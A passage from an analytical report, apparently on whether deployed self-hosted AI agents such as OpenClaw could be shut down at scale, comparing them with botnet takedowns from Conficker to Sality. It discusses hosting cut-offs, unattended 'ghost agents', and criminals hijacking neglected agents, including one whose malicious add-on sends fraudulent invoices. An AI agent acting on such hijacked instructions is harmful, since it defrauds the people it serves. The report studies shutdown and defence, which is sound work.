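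Owners of Cleo, a program that companies use to transfer files, responded much more strongly. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, reports that a median of 1.9 percent of Cleo servers upgraded each month until a critical flaw was announced in late 2024, when the rate rose to 38.4 percent. After a second fix and news that criminals were using the flaw, 63 percent had upgraded by January 2025. So a real attack can get most owners to act within a few months. Yet more than a third of the Cleo servers that Censys continued to see were still running old versions. Cleo servers belonged mainly to companies, which are more likely than a small operator, such as a second-hand bookseller, to have staff who install fixes.

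Censys tracked Jenkins, Cleo and two other business products from January 2024 to May 2026. For each product, the share of servers running the oldest group of versions changed by about one percentage point or less. Censys considers these servers likely to be abandoned. This is the best available evidence that neglected machines can stay online for years, though a steady share does not prove that the same machines were there throughout.

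### Why an old version does not prove neglect

An owner may use an agent every day and never update it. Ines might not have heard of the flaw, or she might worry that a new version would break the connection to her shop. She might have started from a ready-made copy supplied by her hosting company and assume the company maintains it. Hinton cites a survey by the software company Chainguard, which found that larger organisations often leave known flaws in place deliberately.

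An owner can secure an agent poorly and still be actively using it, as the British chief executive was. The seller advertised that the executive was still talking to the agent in real time, which made the access more valuable. The executive could have switched the agent off immediately after hearing a warning. An outside scan of the machine would not have shown whether its owner was still using the agent or had left months earlier.

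A current version doesn't prove that somebody is paying attention either, since an owner can schedule automatic updates on a server and then forget it. The date when the owner last logged in or answered a message from the agent would be better evidence. Scanners can't see either date, though a hosting company or messaging service may have some of this information. The 78 percent figure suggests that compliance with a shutdown request could be a problem. If most visible owners had not installed a free fix that protected them after eleven days, it would be optimistic to expect nearly all of them to obey a request that costs them money.

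### What a hosting cut-off could reach

Hosting companies can stop an agent without its owner's help, and a few of them host a large share of the visible agents. In SecurityScorecard's February data, 45 percent of instances were on Alibaba Cloud and 24.5 percent on the American company DigitalOcean, so two companies could have suspended almost 70 percent. CyberDesserts' figures for 31 March show about 14,000 instances at Tencent, 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu, which together are about half of the 63,070 total.

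Alibaba's share ranges from 19 percent in one count to 45 percent in another. Censys put it at 30 percent or more in January but warned that its own view was probably biased. By a reasonable estimate, three large companies could reach half to three-quarters of the agents that scanners can see.

The three Chinese companies host about 50 percent of the visible agents, but they could cut off a smaller share of all agents, because agents in people's homes rarely show up in scans. Suppose the 63,070 visible agents were a third of the total, and the three companies hosted a tenth of the hidden ones. A cut-off by all three would then cover about 44,000 of 189,000 agents, or 23 percent. Both assumptions are guesses, and nobody has published the figures needed to replace them. Still, the calculation suggests that 50 percent probably overstates the coverage of a hosting cut-off.

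Suspending a server also stops everything else on it. About half of the machines in the March data also had a web server, and thousands had a database. Some of those databases may have been empty tests, but others may have held a business's orders. A hosting company could limit the damage by blocking only the agent's port, but that would only cut off access to the control panel, and the agent could still call its model and send email.

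The three companies would also need a reason to act together. In March 2026 Chinese authorities barred state enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices, but the local governments of Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on it. The restriction did not apply to the commercial servers that make up most of the Chinese total. A foreign government would need Beijing's cooperation to get those servers switched off.

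Cutting off hosting works best on unattended agents, whose owners would miss a warning. An attentive owner can soon restart an agent with another hosting company, but an unattended one stays off unless it has already copied its files elsewhere.

### Agents that nobody looks after

Etay Maor told VentureBeat that companies were already trying out agents, losing interest and leaving them running on their networks with their passwords intact. He called these "ghost agents" but did not say how many there were. Nobody appears to have measured how long abandoned AI agents keep running, or what share of OpenClaw agents are unattended. The counts of exposed panels do not record why a panel disappeared, so they cannot show how often agents stop for each possible reason.

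*Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes a camera system, run partly by an AI agent, that photographed developing fruit flies in an incubator for 26 days. The agent was logged out for 11 of those days, but the camera kept taking pictures because a separate program controlled it. Earlier, while the system was being developed, someone working on something unrelated stopped a service, which halted the photography, and nobody noticed for 51 hours. This was one laboratory instrument whose owners had an interest in it, but it suggests that an agent can stop while the programs around it keep running, and that an accidental interruption can permanently stop an unattended process if nothing restarts it.

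An OpenClaw agent with an expired key or an empty credit balance would similarly lose access to its model, but its control panel would still respond to scans. Some of the 54,000 panels counted in July may therefore belong to agents that had already stopped doing anything.

Unpaid hosting bills stop more, because the hosting company eventually suspends the whole server. If the owner pays by card, payments could continue until the card expires or the bank closes the account, which may take years. An agent on an old laptop in a cupboard runs until the laptop breaks or someone unplugs it.

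A neglected copy is more likely to break because something around it changes than because an update fails, since nobody is updating it. For example, a model provider may retire the model it calls, or a messaging service may drop an old way of connecting. An agent with several models and message channels would remain useful through more of these changes.

Someone else may also take over an abandoned agent before any of this happens. Suwansathit and colleagues count 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, about six a day, and a copy left untouched since January has none of the resulting fixes. CyberDesserts reports that on 31 March the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 addresses probing the port that OpenClaw normally uses and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software uses that port too, so not all of this probing was aimed at agents. But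 whoever takes over a neglected copy can put in a working key, and the agent will start acting again on their instructions.

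## Conficker and Mirai: waiting for owners to clean their machines

A botnet is a set of computers infected with malicious software and controlled remotely without their owners' consent. Like a population of self-hosted agents, it runs on machines that belong to many separate people, and there is no single place to shut it down. Defenders can cut the machines off from the criminals who control them, or try to get the owners to remove the software. After the Conficker botnet appeared in November 2008, defenders largely managed to cut off its machines, but the work of getting the software removed was still unfinished six years later.

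### How Conficker received its orders

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself across a network. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed four weeks before the worm appeared, and it spread quickly because many people had not installed the fix. In January 2009 about 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it, according to an estimate in the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). That report, written for the US government to record lessons learned, draws on interviews with 15 of the defenders. A year after the outbreak, the worm was on between five and thirteen million computers.

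Infected computers need a way to receive orders. If a worm always contacts the same few internet addresses, defenders can find those addresses in its code and shut them down. Conficker instead computed a new list of 250 domain names (the readable part of a web address, such as example.com) every day. Every infected machine computed the same list and tried its names every three hours. Most were gibberish that nobody owned, so the worm's author could run the same calculation, register one of the names, and leave new instructions there.

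The worm's author needed only one of the 250 names each day, while defenders who wanted to isolate the machines needed all of them. But researchers soon reverse-engineered the worm and learned how it calculated the names, so they could register them in advance. They pointed the names at their own servers, a technique known as sinkholing. When infected machines contacted these servers, the servers recorded where each connection came from and sent no commands.

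The defenders could not use the sinkhole to make the machines delete the worm. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, explains that Conficker accepted new code only with a valid digital signature, and presumably only the worm's author had the key to make one. That left the owners to clean their own machines.

### Blocking 50,000 names a day

A registry manages the domain names with one ending, or top-level domain, such as .com or .cn. The first two versions of Conficker used at most eight endings, and three companies ran five of them. In early February 2009 people from those companies met in Atlanta with Microsoft, security researchers, the FBI and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide. They became the core of the Conficker Working Group. China's registry agreed to block its share of the names after a local holiday. By 12 February the group had registered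 every Conficker name for the next ten days.

The worm's author responded within weeks with a new version. From 1 April, it would use a daily list of 50,000 domain names under about 110 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than a hundred countries to help. ICANN had never tried to reach all of them in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. Its staff sent each registry its own list of names to block, and the vast majority cooperated. Nothing happened on 1 April, although the news media had predicted disaster.

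But in March the group had mistakenly left a few domain names unregistered (the Rendon Group counts two in one passage and three in another), and Conficker's author used them to move machines to the new version. In all, nearly a million computers switched to it. The new version could also pass code directly from one infected machine to another, without using a domain name. About a week after 1 April, the author used this route to install fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought it at $50 to $100 each.

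The several million machines that still had the older versions stayed cut off. All but one of the people the Rendon Group interviewed considered the effort at least a qualified success, because the author never used the botnet for a major attack.

### What one registry could undo

Each machine infected with an older version tried the whole list, so a single missed name could have reached every infected machine that was online that day. The newer version had each machine try only 500 of the 50,000 names, so one missed name would reach about 1 percent of the machines.

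A registry that refused to help would leave many more names open and could undo the work of the other 109. If the names were spread evenly over 110 endings, each registry would have about 450 of them a day. If each machine picked its 500 at random, the author could reach half the machines in a day by registering 70 of the open names, and 99 percent by registering all 450.

A few registries told the group that blocking the names would break their national law, and Piscitello writes that others would not act without a court order. Because there was a new list every day, even a one-day wait for an order could hamper the response. The Rendon Group nevertheless reports that the defenders blocked every name on 1 April. This is hard to reconcile with the refusals, unless somebody secured the names in those countries another way.

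Some country registries later said they would stop cooperating. The group could do without them because the older and larger part of the botnet used only eight domain endings, and the registries for all eight stayed. Keeping those registries together was a weakest-link problem, but a manageable one, because the main participants could meet in one room and none of them gained anything from the worm's survival.

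Blocking also affected bystanders, since the worm sometimes generated domain names that already belonged to someone. Infected machines were due to contact a Southwest Airlines domain on 13 March 2009, so the airline redirected it to a sinkhole to keep the traffic from swamping its website. The group also took a few legitimate sites offline by mistake, but restored them promptly.

### Who paid

At first one small company, Support Intelligence, paid much of the cost, registering 500 domain names a day with its own money. Piscitello calls this arrangement unsustainable, even after Microsoft and other companies contributed. ICANN then waived its fees, and most of the companies that sell domain names charged the group nothing.

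The registries still had to pay staff to block names and check for collisions with real websites, and nobody compensated them. Some registries that wanted to leave gave this as a reason. Many of the group's members had full-time jobs and did the work at night and on weekends. Several told the Rendon Group that a few paid staff would have helped, and some thought paid staff might have prevented the errors in March.

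In an earlier case, in late 2008, the security company FireEye and its partners registered domain names before the criminals behind Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam, could register them. They stopped after about two weeks because FireEye could not fund the effort indefinitely, and the criminals regained control. Such a cut-off lasts only as long as somebody keeps paying for it, and Conficker's defenders were soon asking when they could stop. One of them thought that another botnet, Zeus, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

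### Six years of cleanup

Members of the group called their attempt to get the infected machines cleaned a complete failure. Asghari and colleagues measured how slow the cleaning was, using the sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014.

The researchers faced the same difficulty as people who count OpenClaw agents, because an internet address doesn't reliably identify one machine. A German home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, so one infected computer could appear under seven addresses in a week, while a Dutch computer might keep the same address for months. They therefore counted the addresses seen in each hour, which misses computers that are switched off but makes countries easier to compare.

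In most of the 62 countries studied, the number of infections rose, levelled off, and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. If *H* is the number at the peak, the number left after *t* weeks is *H*e^(−γ*t*), where γ is the decay rate. The median rate was 0.009, so infections fell by 37 percent a year. They fell by 23 percent in the slowest countries and by more than 50 percent in the fastest. At the median rate, owners take about 18 months to clean half the machines and nearly ten years to clean 99 percent. Almost a million machines were still infected at the end of the study.

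No single event seems to explain the decline. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, about two years after Microsoft released its fix but before police arrested several people linked to the fake antivirus business in 2011. Asghari and colleagues think that the worm ran out of vulnerable machines, and that people then cleaned or replaced the infected machines one by one.

Several governments and industry groups had tried to speed this up. Germany opened a centre in 2010 that identified infected customers through their internet providers and offered them free removal tools and a telephone helpline. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands ran similar campaigns. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in these countries than elsewhere (p = 0.54). With so few countries running campaigns, the comparison could have missed a modest effect, and Germany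 had dealt with much of its Conficker problem before the centre opened.

The campaigns may also have failed to get internet providers to act. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed on the Conficker data, but the providers may have seen little reason to spend money on a botnet that no longer had a controller. Two North American providers that did notify their customers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected. Still, both providers had relatively low peaks of infection. Finland, which has had a notification system since 2005, also had consistently low rates. Persistent work by providers may therefore help, even if national campaigns had no visible effect.

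### Why a machine stays infected for years

Sinkholing changes which server an infected machine reaches, but it leaves the worm on the machine. Conficker used little computing power, so owners rarely noticed it. It also turned off automatic updates and common antivirus programs, blocked security companies' websites, and deleted the restore points owners could have used to return the computer to an earlier state. These changes kept protecting the worm long after its author had lost contact with it.

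The worm could also return to a cleaned computer. A person might copy their files to a USB stick, clean the computer, and reinfect it by plugging the stick back in. The Rendon Group reports that this happened to hospital equipment. As late as May 2009, Symantec estimated that Conficker was infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some it had infected before.

Pirated copies of Windows made matters worse because their users often turned off updates, fearing that Microsoft would disable the software. Infection peaks in countries with high piracy rates were about 5.5 times as high as those in countries with low rates, after allowing for general computer development and how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Asghari and colleagues conclude that automatic updates and cleaning that needs no action from the owner are among the strongest tools available. In many countries Conficker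 disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so its victims seem to have been less likely than average to replace their computers.

A botnet that has lost its controller does less harm, so the people who could clean it up have less reason to do so. But its machines remain easy targets. When the researchers compared sinkhole data from Conficker and GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, they found 15 percent of the GameoverZeus addresses in the Conficker data. When they compared the lists day by day to reduce errors from changing addresses, the overlap was 6 percent, still far more than chance would produce.

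A botnet can keep spreading with nobody in charge. Mozi infects home routers and video recorders, which pass the software to one another without a central server. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out a program meant to disable it. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still reports an average of about 12,500 infected hosts a day in 2025, compared with roughly 17,000 in a 2022 study. The researchers saw no evidence that Mozi's original maintainers had returned, so new infections seem to be replacing many of the devices that drop out.

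### An experiment with Mirai's victims

Mirai, which infected home devices from 2016, gave researchers a chance to test what makes owners clean their devices. It broke into internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers by trying factory-set passwords. At its peak it controlled hundreds of thousands of devices, which flooded websites with traffic. The devices' owners often did not know that a camera could be infected.

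For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European internet provider that had several million customers. Unlike outsiders, the provider could match an infected address to a customer. Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to one of three groups.

The provider quarantined the first group. These customers could reach only 41 approved websites, including online banking and sources of cleaning tools. If they tried to visit any other site, they saw a page explaining the infection. They also received the explanation by email. The second group got only the email, and the third heard nothing for 14 days. The researchers also followed customers outside the randomised experiment, including an earlier group that the provider had quarantined with a more technical notice.

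| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised: quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Randomised: email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Randomised: no notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Earlier quarantine, more technical notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Customers of a cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

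Quarantine helped (p = 0.036), but the groups were small, so the gap of 18 percentage points between quarantine and no notice could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 33. Email made no measurable difference, though an experiment this small could have missed a benefit of up to about 20 points.

Interviews suggest that the email did so little because many customers never read it. Of the 16 interviewed customers in that group, only 8 remembered receiving it and 6 remembered reading it. All 18 interviewed customers from the randomised quarantine group had read their notice. Quarantine also gave people a reason to act, since their internet connection depended on it.

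Many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third of those in quarantine ran a virus scanner on a computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. But disconnecting a device takes little understanding, and around 40 percent of those in quarantine told the provider that they had done it, compared with 7.5 percent of those who got only the email.

Surprisingly, three-quarters of the customers who were not notified were clean within two weeks. Mirai was usually stored only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removed it. Business customers probably left their equipment on for longer, which may explain their slower recovery. A worm that survived a restart, as Conficker did, would be much harder to remove by accident.

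### Reinfection and the limits of the sample

Restarting a device removes Mirai but leaves the weak password in place. Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices in a lab, restarted them, and reconnected them to the internet. Mirai reinfected six of them, in less than an hour on average and in under two minutes for the router. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it blocked further login attempts for half an hour after each failure.

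In people's homes, though, reinfection was rare. Of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group, only 5 showed signs of Mirai again in the next five months. Changed passwords and disconnected devices might explain some of this, but most of the customers who received no notice also stayed clean for at least three more weeks. The researchers could not explain why homes differed from the laboratory.

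They also could not inspect the devices directly, so they counted a customer as clean when the connection stopped producing Mirai's distinctive traffic, then watched for another 21 days. The traffic returned for 34 customers, whom they reclassified as infected. The results come from one provider and one kind of malware, and the researchers expected cleanup rates to fall as malware learned to survive restarts.

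Providers may not adopt quarantine despite these results, because it costs them money and annoys customers. Eighteen of the 97 people in the earlier group said they could not work because of it, and five threatened to cancel their contracts. Only a fraction of internet providers had a quarantine system at the time.

### Notices to owners since then

Recent research gives little reason to expect more from ordinary warnings. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) reviews earlier campaigns to warn owners of vulnerable systems and finds that the share who fixed the problem mostly ranged from under 2.25 percent to about 30 percent. One campaign reached 57 percent, but it began three weeks after a widely publicised announcement of the flaw, and the researchers had first excluded 56 percent of the vulnerable machines because the people responsible probably could not fix them. Results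 were better when an internet provider passed on the warning through a channel its customers trusted.

Even motivated owners can fail to finish cleaning their devices. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a website where people can check their home devices for infection, and cites a study in which only four of 17 owners of infected devices completed every recommended step. The website helped some visitors clean their devices, but such a service reaches only people who have heard of it or already suspect a problem.

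Hosting companies are an alternative because they know who rents each server. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of companies that host many customers' websites on shared machines, finds that many of these companies do not closely monitor abuse or make customers fix known flaws. It also reports that outsiders still struggle to identify website owners in large numbers, and suggests a shared database of contacts. Such a database would also help anyone trying to warn agent operators.

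### An infected owner and an agent's operator

The owners in the Mirai experiment did not want to keep the malware, and to remove it they only had to restart a device or, at worst, give up using a camera. Ines chose her agent, pays for it, and would lose $400 by stopping it. The share of operators who would obey an order to stop is therefore probably lower than the 92 percent of owners who cleaned up in quarantine.

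If Ines wanted to comply, she would find it much easier than the provider's customers did. The provider could not tell them which device was infected, and some customers never worked it out. Ines knows where her agent runs and can stop it with one command. A population of willing and attentive operators might easily beat the 26-hour median.

Quarantine would work less well against operators who are unwilling to shut down their agents. Customers could usually restore their own connection by filling in a form that said what they had done, and the provider could not check whether it was true. Çetin, Altena and colleagues counted 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers in 2017, so some customers were quarantined more than once. An infected customer had little to gain by lying on the form, but an operator who wanted to keep an agent running would have a good reason to lie.

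The provider would also struggle to find the agents, because they do not scan the internet for new victims, which made Mirai detectable. Few would disappear by accident, because OpenClaw normally restarts when the machine does.

The Conficker cut-off worked well because the infected machines could not look for a new controller on their own. Conficker's author had to reach them before changing how they received orders, and the defenders had blocked that contact. An AI agent's operator can switch to another model if a provider refuses service, so a cut-off by model providers would have to cover every substitute.

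Unattended agents are more like Conficker's leftover machines. They may disappear faster than 37 percent a year, because they need a working key and a server that someone is still paying for. But if a model provider had already cut them off, they would seem harmless, even though they still held their owners' passwords. A hosting company would then have as little reason to remove them as internet providers had to clean up Conficker.

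## Emotet, Qakbot and Sality: acting without the owners

The people fighting Conficker had to wait for owners to clean their machines, because the worm accepted new code only if the worm's author had signed it. Police have found ways into other botnets, and since 2011 they have stopped or deleted malicious programs on computers whose owners did nothing.

### Coreflood: a stop command that had to be repeated

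Coreflood recorded what people typed and helped criminals steal their financial information. It infected more than two million computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. On 12 April 2011 US authorities seized the five servers that controlled it, along with 29 domain names by Krebs on Security's (2011) count. A federal court in Connecticut let them run substitute servers. When an infected computer in the United States contacted a substitute server for orders, the server sent Coreflood a command to stop running.

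The command worked because Coreflood, unlike many newer botnets, did not check whether a command really came from its controllers (Virus Bulletin, *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet*, 2011).

The authorities had to keep repeating the command because it stopped Coreflood without uninstalling it. In the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), the US government told the court that Coreflood tried to run whenever an infected computer restarted. The computer then contacted the substitute server and received the command again. Without the server, Coreflood would have kept running after a restart until somebody removed it.

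Infected computers in the United States contacted the server about 800,000 times on 13 April and fewer than 100,000 times on 22 April, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently* (2011). The government described this as a reduction of nearly 90 percent in the size of the botnet, but it was counting contacts, so a computer that restarted three times in a day could count three times. The count also missed computers that were off, as many office computers would have been on 22 April, which was Good Friday. Still, the decline lasted, and an FBI agent later testified that the botnet had shrunk by more than 95 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*.

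Contacts from other countries fell by more than 75 percent over the same ten days, although the server sent no stop commands abroad. So the commands probably did not cause most of the decline. The government's explanation was that Coreflood could no longer update itself, which gave antivirus companies time to recognise its latest version. FBI notices had also reached more owners in the United States than elsewhere.

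The stop command did give owners time. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. The U.S. government reported that, because the program was no longer running, the hospital's staff could investigate and repair the damage instead of rushing to stop the infected computers from leaking data.

The FBI deleted Coreflood as a separate step, and only for owners who agreed in writing. By June it had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 victims, an average of nearly 800 per victim, and none reported any harm. Asking for consent is practical when one signature covers 800 computers, but it would be much slower if most owners had only one.

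The FBI then told the court that it no longer needed the substitute server. The decline had levelled off, and monitoring the server took up investigators' time. The FBI's agent acknowledged that Coreflood would start running again on the computers that still had it. But the government would keep the domain names, so the criminals could not use them to reach those computers.

### Emotet: removed in April, back in November

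Emotet usually arrived by email and then installed other criminals' software, including ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes a 2017 infection that disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million.

In January 2021 police from several countries took over Emotet's servers. They found the internet addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020, about 45,000 of them in the United States. Around 26 January, according to an FBI warrant application cited by the law firm Alston & Bird, police outside the United States replaced the malware on servers in their own countries with a file they had written. Emotet was already programmed to download updates from those servers,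 so infected computers downloaded the police file. The file stopped Emotet's controllers from communicating with those computers, but it did not remove the other malicious programs that Emotet had installed.

Emotet itself stayed on the computers for another three months. Germany's federal police, the BKA, had planted code that would uninstall it on 25 April, and until then the machines contacted police servers, which collected evidence. According to an analysis by the security company Malwarebytes, cited in TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, the code deleted the entries that made Emotet start automatically, then tried and failed to move the program file. Emotet would no longer start, but its file remained on the computers.

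It is unclear how many computers this reached. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) gives roughly one million, and notes some uncertainty about whether the removal covered the United States. The BKA referred to more than 50,000 systems it had redirected to its own servers. The January figure of 1.6 million covers more than nine months, during which some owners would have cleaned their computers and some computers would have changed address. None of the three figures counts successful removals.

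Emotet was then quiet until 15 November 2021, when Duncan's *Emotet Returns* (2021) recorded new infections and emails. Its operators did not need their old machines, because another botnet, TrickBot, was installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled (The Record, *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, 2021). A year later Emotet was sending hundreds of thousands of emails a day, according to Proofpoint's *A Comprehensive Look at Emotet’s Fall 2022 Return*, though possibly under new management.

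The operation was still worthwhile because it gave potential victims almost ten months without new Emotet attacks. The head of the BKA says such operations became a regular tool after Emotet, and that his force now carries out several a year. Arrests are harder. In heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation*, he says all 20 people wanted after a later operation were in Russia.

### Qakbot and PlugX: deletion without consent

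The US government stopped Coreflood through a civil lawsuit against 13 unnamed defendants, who never appeared in court. It used search warrants for later operations. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers spread across five or more court districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners but do not need their consent.

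The FBI used such warrants against Qakbot, which, like Emotet, gave ransomware gangs a way into computers. In August 2023 it redirected Qakbot's traffic to its own servers and used them to instruct infected computers to download an uninstaller. The Justice Department said the FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. Some of these may have been offline when the uninstaller went out. The department credited partners including police in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia.

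PlugX was a spying tool, one version of which spread on USB sticks. The Justice Department attributes that version to Mustang Panda, a hacking group that it says the Chinese government paid. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over an internet address that this version contacted for commands, after its controllers had apparently abandoned the address. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, and Sekoia worked out how to send it. The FBI obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States by early January 2025. France ran a parallel operation and offered the method to other governments.

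Unlike with Coreflood, the FBI did not wait for owners' permission to remove Qakbot or PlugX. It notified PlugX victims through their internet providers. In both operations the authorities limited themselves to the malware and said they had not collected the owners' files. The Qakbot uninstaller did not remove other malicious programs, and the PlugX command could not clean infected USB sticks that were not plugged in.

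Qakbot's operators soon returned. Microsoft reported a small email campaign with a new version in December 2023, less than four months after the removal. In May 2025 US prosecutors charged the botnet's alleged leader. The indictment alleges that his group switched to a method that needed no botnet, flooding employees with spam and then tricking them into giving access to their company's computers. Mustang Panda also carried on, and researchers attributed new attacks and new tools to it later in 2025.

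Software is much easier to remove when nobody is defending it. PlugX's controllers had left the infected machines alone, so the FBI could work through them over several months. The people running KV-botnet, which hackers in China used for spying, resisted removal. Lumen's *KV-botnet* describes a burst of new break-ins in early December 2023, just as the FBI was taking the botnet down.

Authorities outside the United States have relied on a mixture of laws, and some governments want clearer ones. A 2026 bill before the German Bundestag would give the BKA and the border and railway police explicit powers to repel cyberattacks. Germany planted the Emotet removal code in 2021, so the bill suggests that its government thinks existing powers don't cover everything police now want to do.

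### Sality: isolating machines that had no central server

Police could take over Coreflood and Emotet because infected machines contacted a few central servers. Sality, which dates from 2003, had no central servers. Its machines passed instructions and programs to each other over a peer-to-peer network. Each machine kept a list of other infected machines it could reach over the internet and regularly checked whether they were still online.

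On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with the FBI and other authorities, used those lists to break up the network. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that Sality machines accepted any computer that responded in the expected way, without checking who ran it, so the defenders could join the network. They made infected machines drop one another from their lists, then filled the empty places with their own servers. They started with the best-connected machines, which held the network together. Most of the others were behind firewalls, so the defenders had to wait for those machines to contact them during routine checks.

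This cut more than 15,000 machines off from one another and from Sality's operator. Police in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania also seized domains from which the machines could have downloaded new programs. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports that the police work began in 2017, according to Europol.

The machines remained infected. Sality checked a digital signature before it ran a new program, so it presumably would have rejected an uninstaller from the defenders. CrowdStrike warns that programs already installed on the machines are still active. For the past eight years, Sality had mainly distributed a program that replaces the recipient's address in cryptocurrency payments with the operator's. Such a program may need no further orders, so victims could still lose money even though the operator can no longer reach their machines.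 Sality also spreads by attaching itself to other files, which requires no effort from the operator.

Owners still had to learn of the infection and remove it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers and national response teams to identify these owners. The Conficker and Mirai campaigns suggest this will be slow.

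CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that the botnet was irrecoverable. The old network may be, because its machines could not receive an update to fix the weakness, but the operator could build another. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, notes that police have not arrested anyone or publicly identified the operator, and that it is unclear whether the action will prevent an attempt to rebuild.

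The botnet had also been shrinking for years. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) cites Europol's figure of up to one million machines at its peak. If that figure is comparable with CrowdStrike's 15,000, more than 98 percent of the machines had left the botnet before the defenders acted. Computer replacement and better antivirus software probably removed many more machines than the takedown did. Kapko's figure of 11 million infected devices is closer to a count of internet addresses, which is how Europol describes its own total of 11 million.

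### A backdoor in 1.3 million Android devices

Some owners could not clean their infected devices even if they wanted to. In late October 2026, Google and several partners acted against a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices, mostly TV boxes. The manufacturer, Videostrong, had deliberately built a backdoor into them and sold criminals access to it, according to Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026). The criminals used the boxes to fake views of online ads and to route other people's internet traffic through the owners' home connections.

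Google took legal action to shut down the domains and servers that controlled the backdoor. It also took down the control domains of more than a dozen kinds of malware that the criminals had loaded through it. Google estimates that taking down those domains will cut the criminals off from at least 10 million further devices, because they had also spread the same malware by other means. The figure of 1.3 million infected devices is probably too low. The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) reports that the security company TrendAI counted 1,472,554 between June and October.

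The backdoor is still in the boxes' firmware, the built-in software that starts the device, and owners cannot delete it. If somebody regained control of the servers or domains it contacts, they might be able to use the same boxes again. Owners who want to be safe have to unplug the box.

Google did more than most defenders to limit the supply of new infected devices. It banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices or supplying software to other companies that make them. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Google also fixed the weakness that had let Videostrong load malware when a customer first switched on a box. But Google warns that such criminals switch quickly to new tools.

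An earlier case supports the warning. In December 2024 Germany cut off more than 30,000 devices infected with similar malware called BadBox. SecurityWeek reports that researchers found a BadBox botnet of over 190,000 devices soon afterwards, and that a second version later infected more than a million.

### Control, removal and return

These operations achieved different things, though news reports and official statements call them all takedowns or disruptions. Cutting control stops criminals from sending orders. Removing the software stops it from running on the machine. Preventing a return stops the criminals from rebuilding, on the same machines or on others.

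| Operation | Was control cut? | Was the software removed? | Was a return prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Yes | By the FBI on about 19,000 computers, and by owners on many others | Unclear |
| Emotet, 2021 | Yes | Mostly, though a disabled file remained | No, it was back in under seven months |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Yes | Where the uninstaller ran | No, a new version appeared within four months |
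| PlugX, 2024–25 | Yes, before the deletions | On about 4,258 US computers and networks | No, the group carried on with other tools |
| Sality, 2026 | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Android boxes, 2026 | Yes | No | Partly, through the ban on the manufacturer |

Defenders cut off the criminals' control in all six cases, usually within days once they were ready. They removed the malware only where it would accept a command or file from them. They did not demonstrably prevent a return in any of the cases, because that depends on the criminals and their suppliers, most of whom they could not reach.

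Removing Emotet did not keep it from returning either, since its operators came back through TrickBot's machines. After acting against NetNut, a network of at least two million devices used to sell access to home internet connections, Google similarly concluded that lasting disruption would require action against several connected companies.

### What carries over to AI agents

Cutting control would work well against criminals who had hijacked other people's agents. Suppose the malicious add-on in Ines's agent gets its orders from a server the criminals run. Police could seize the server, and her agent would stop sending fraudulent invoices but keep answering buyers. She would lose nothing, and nobody would need to shut down the population of agents.

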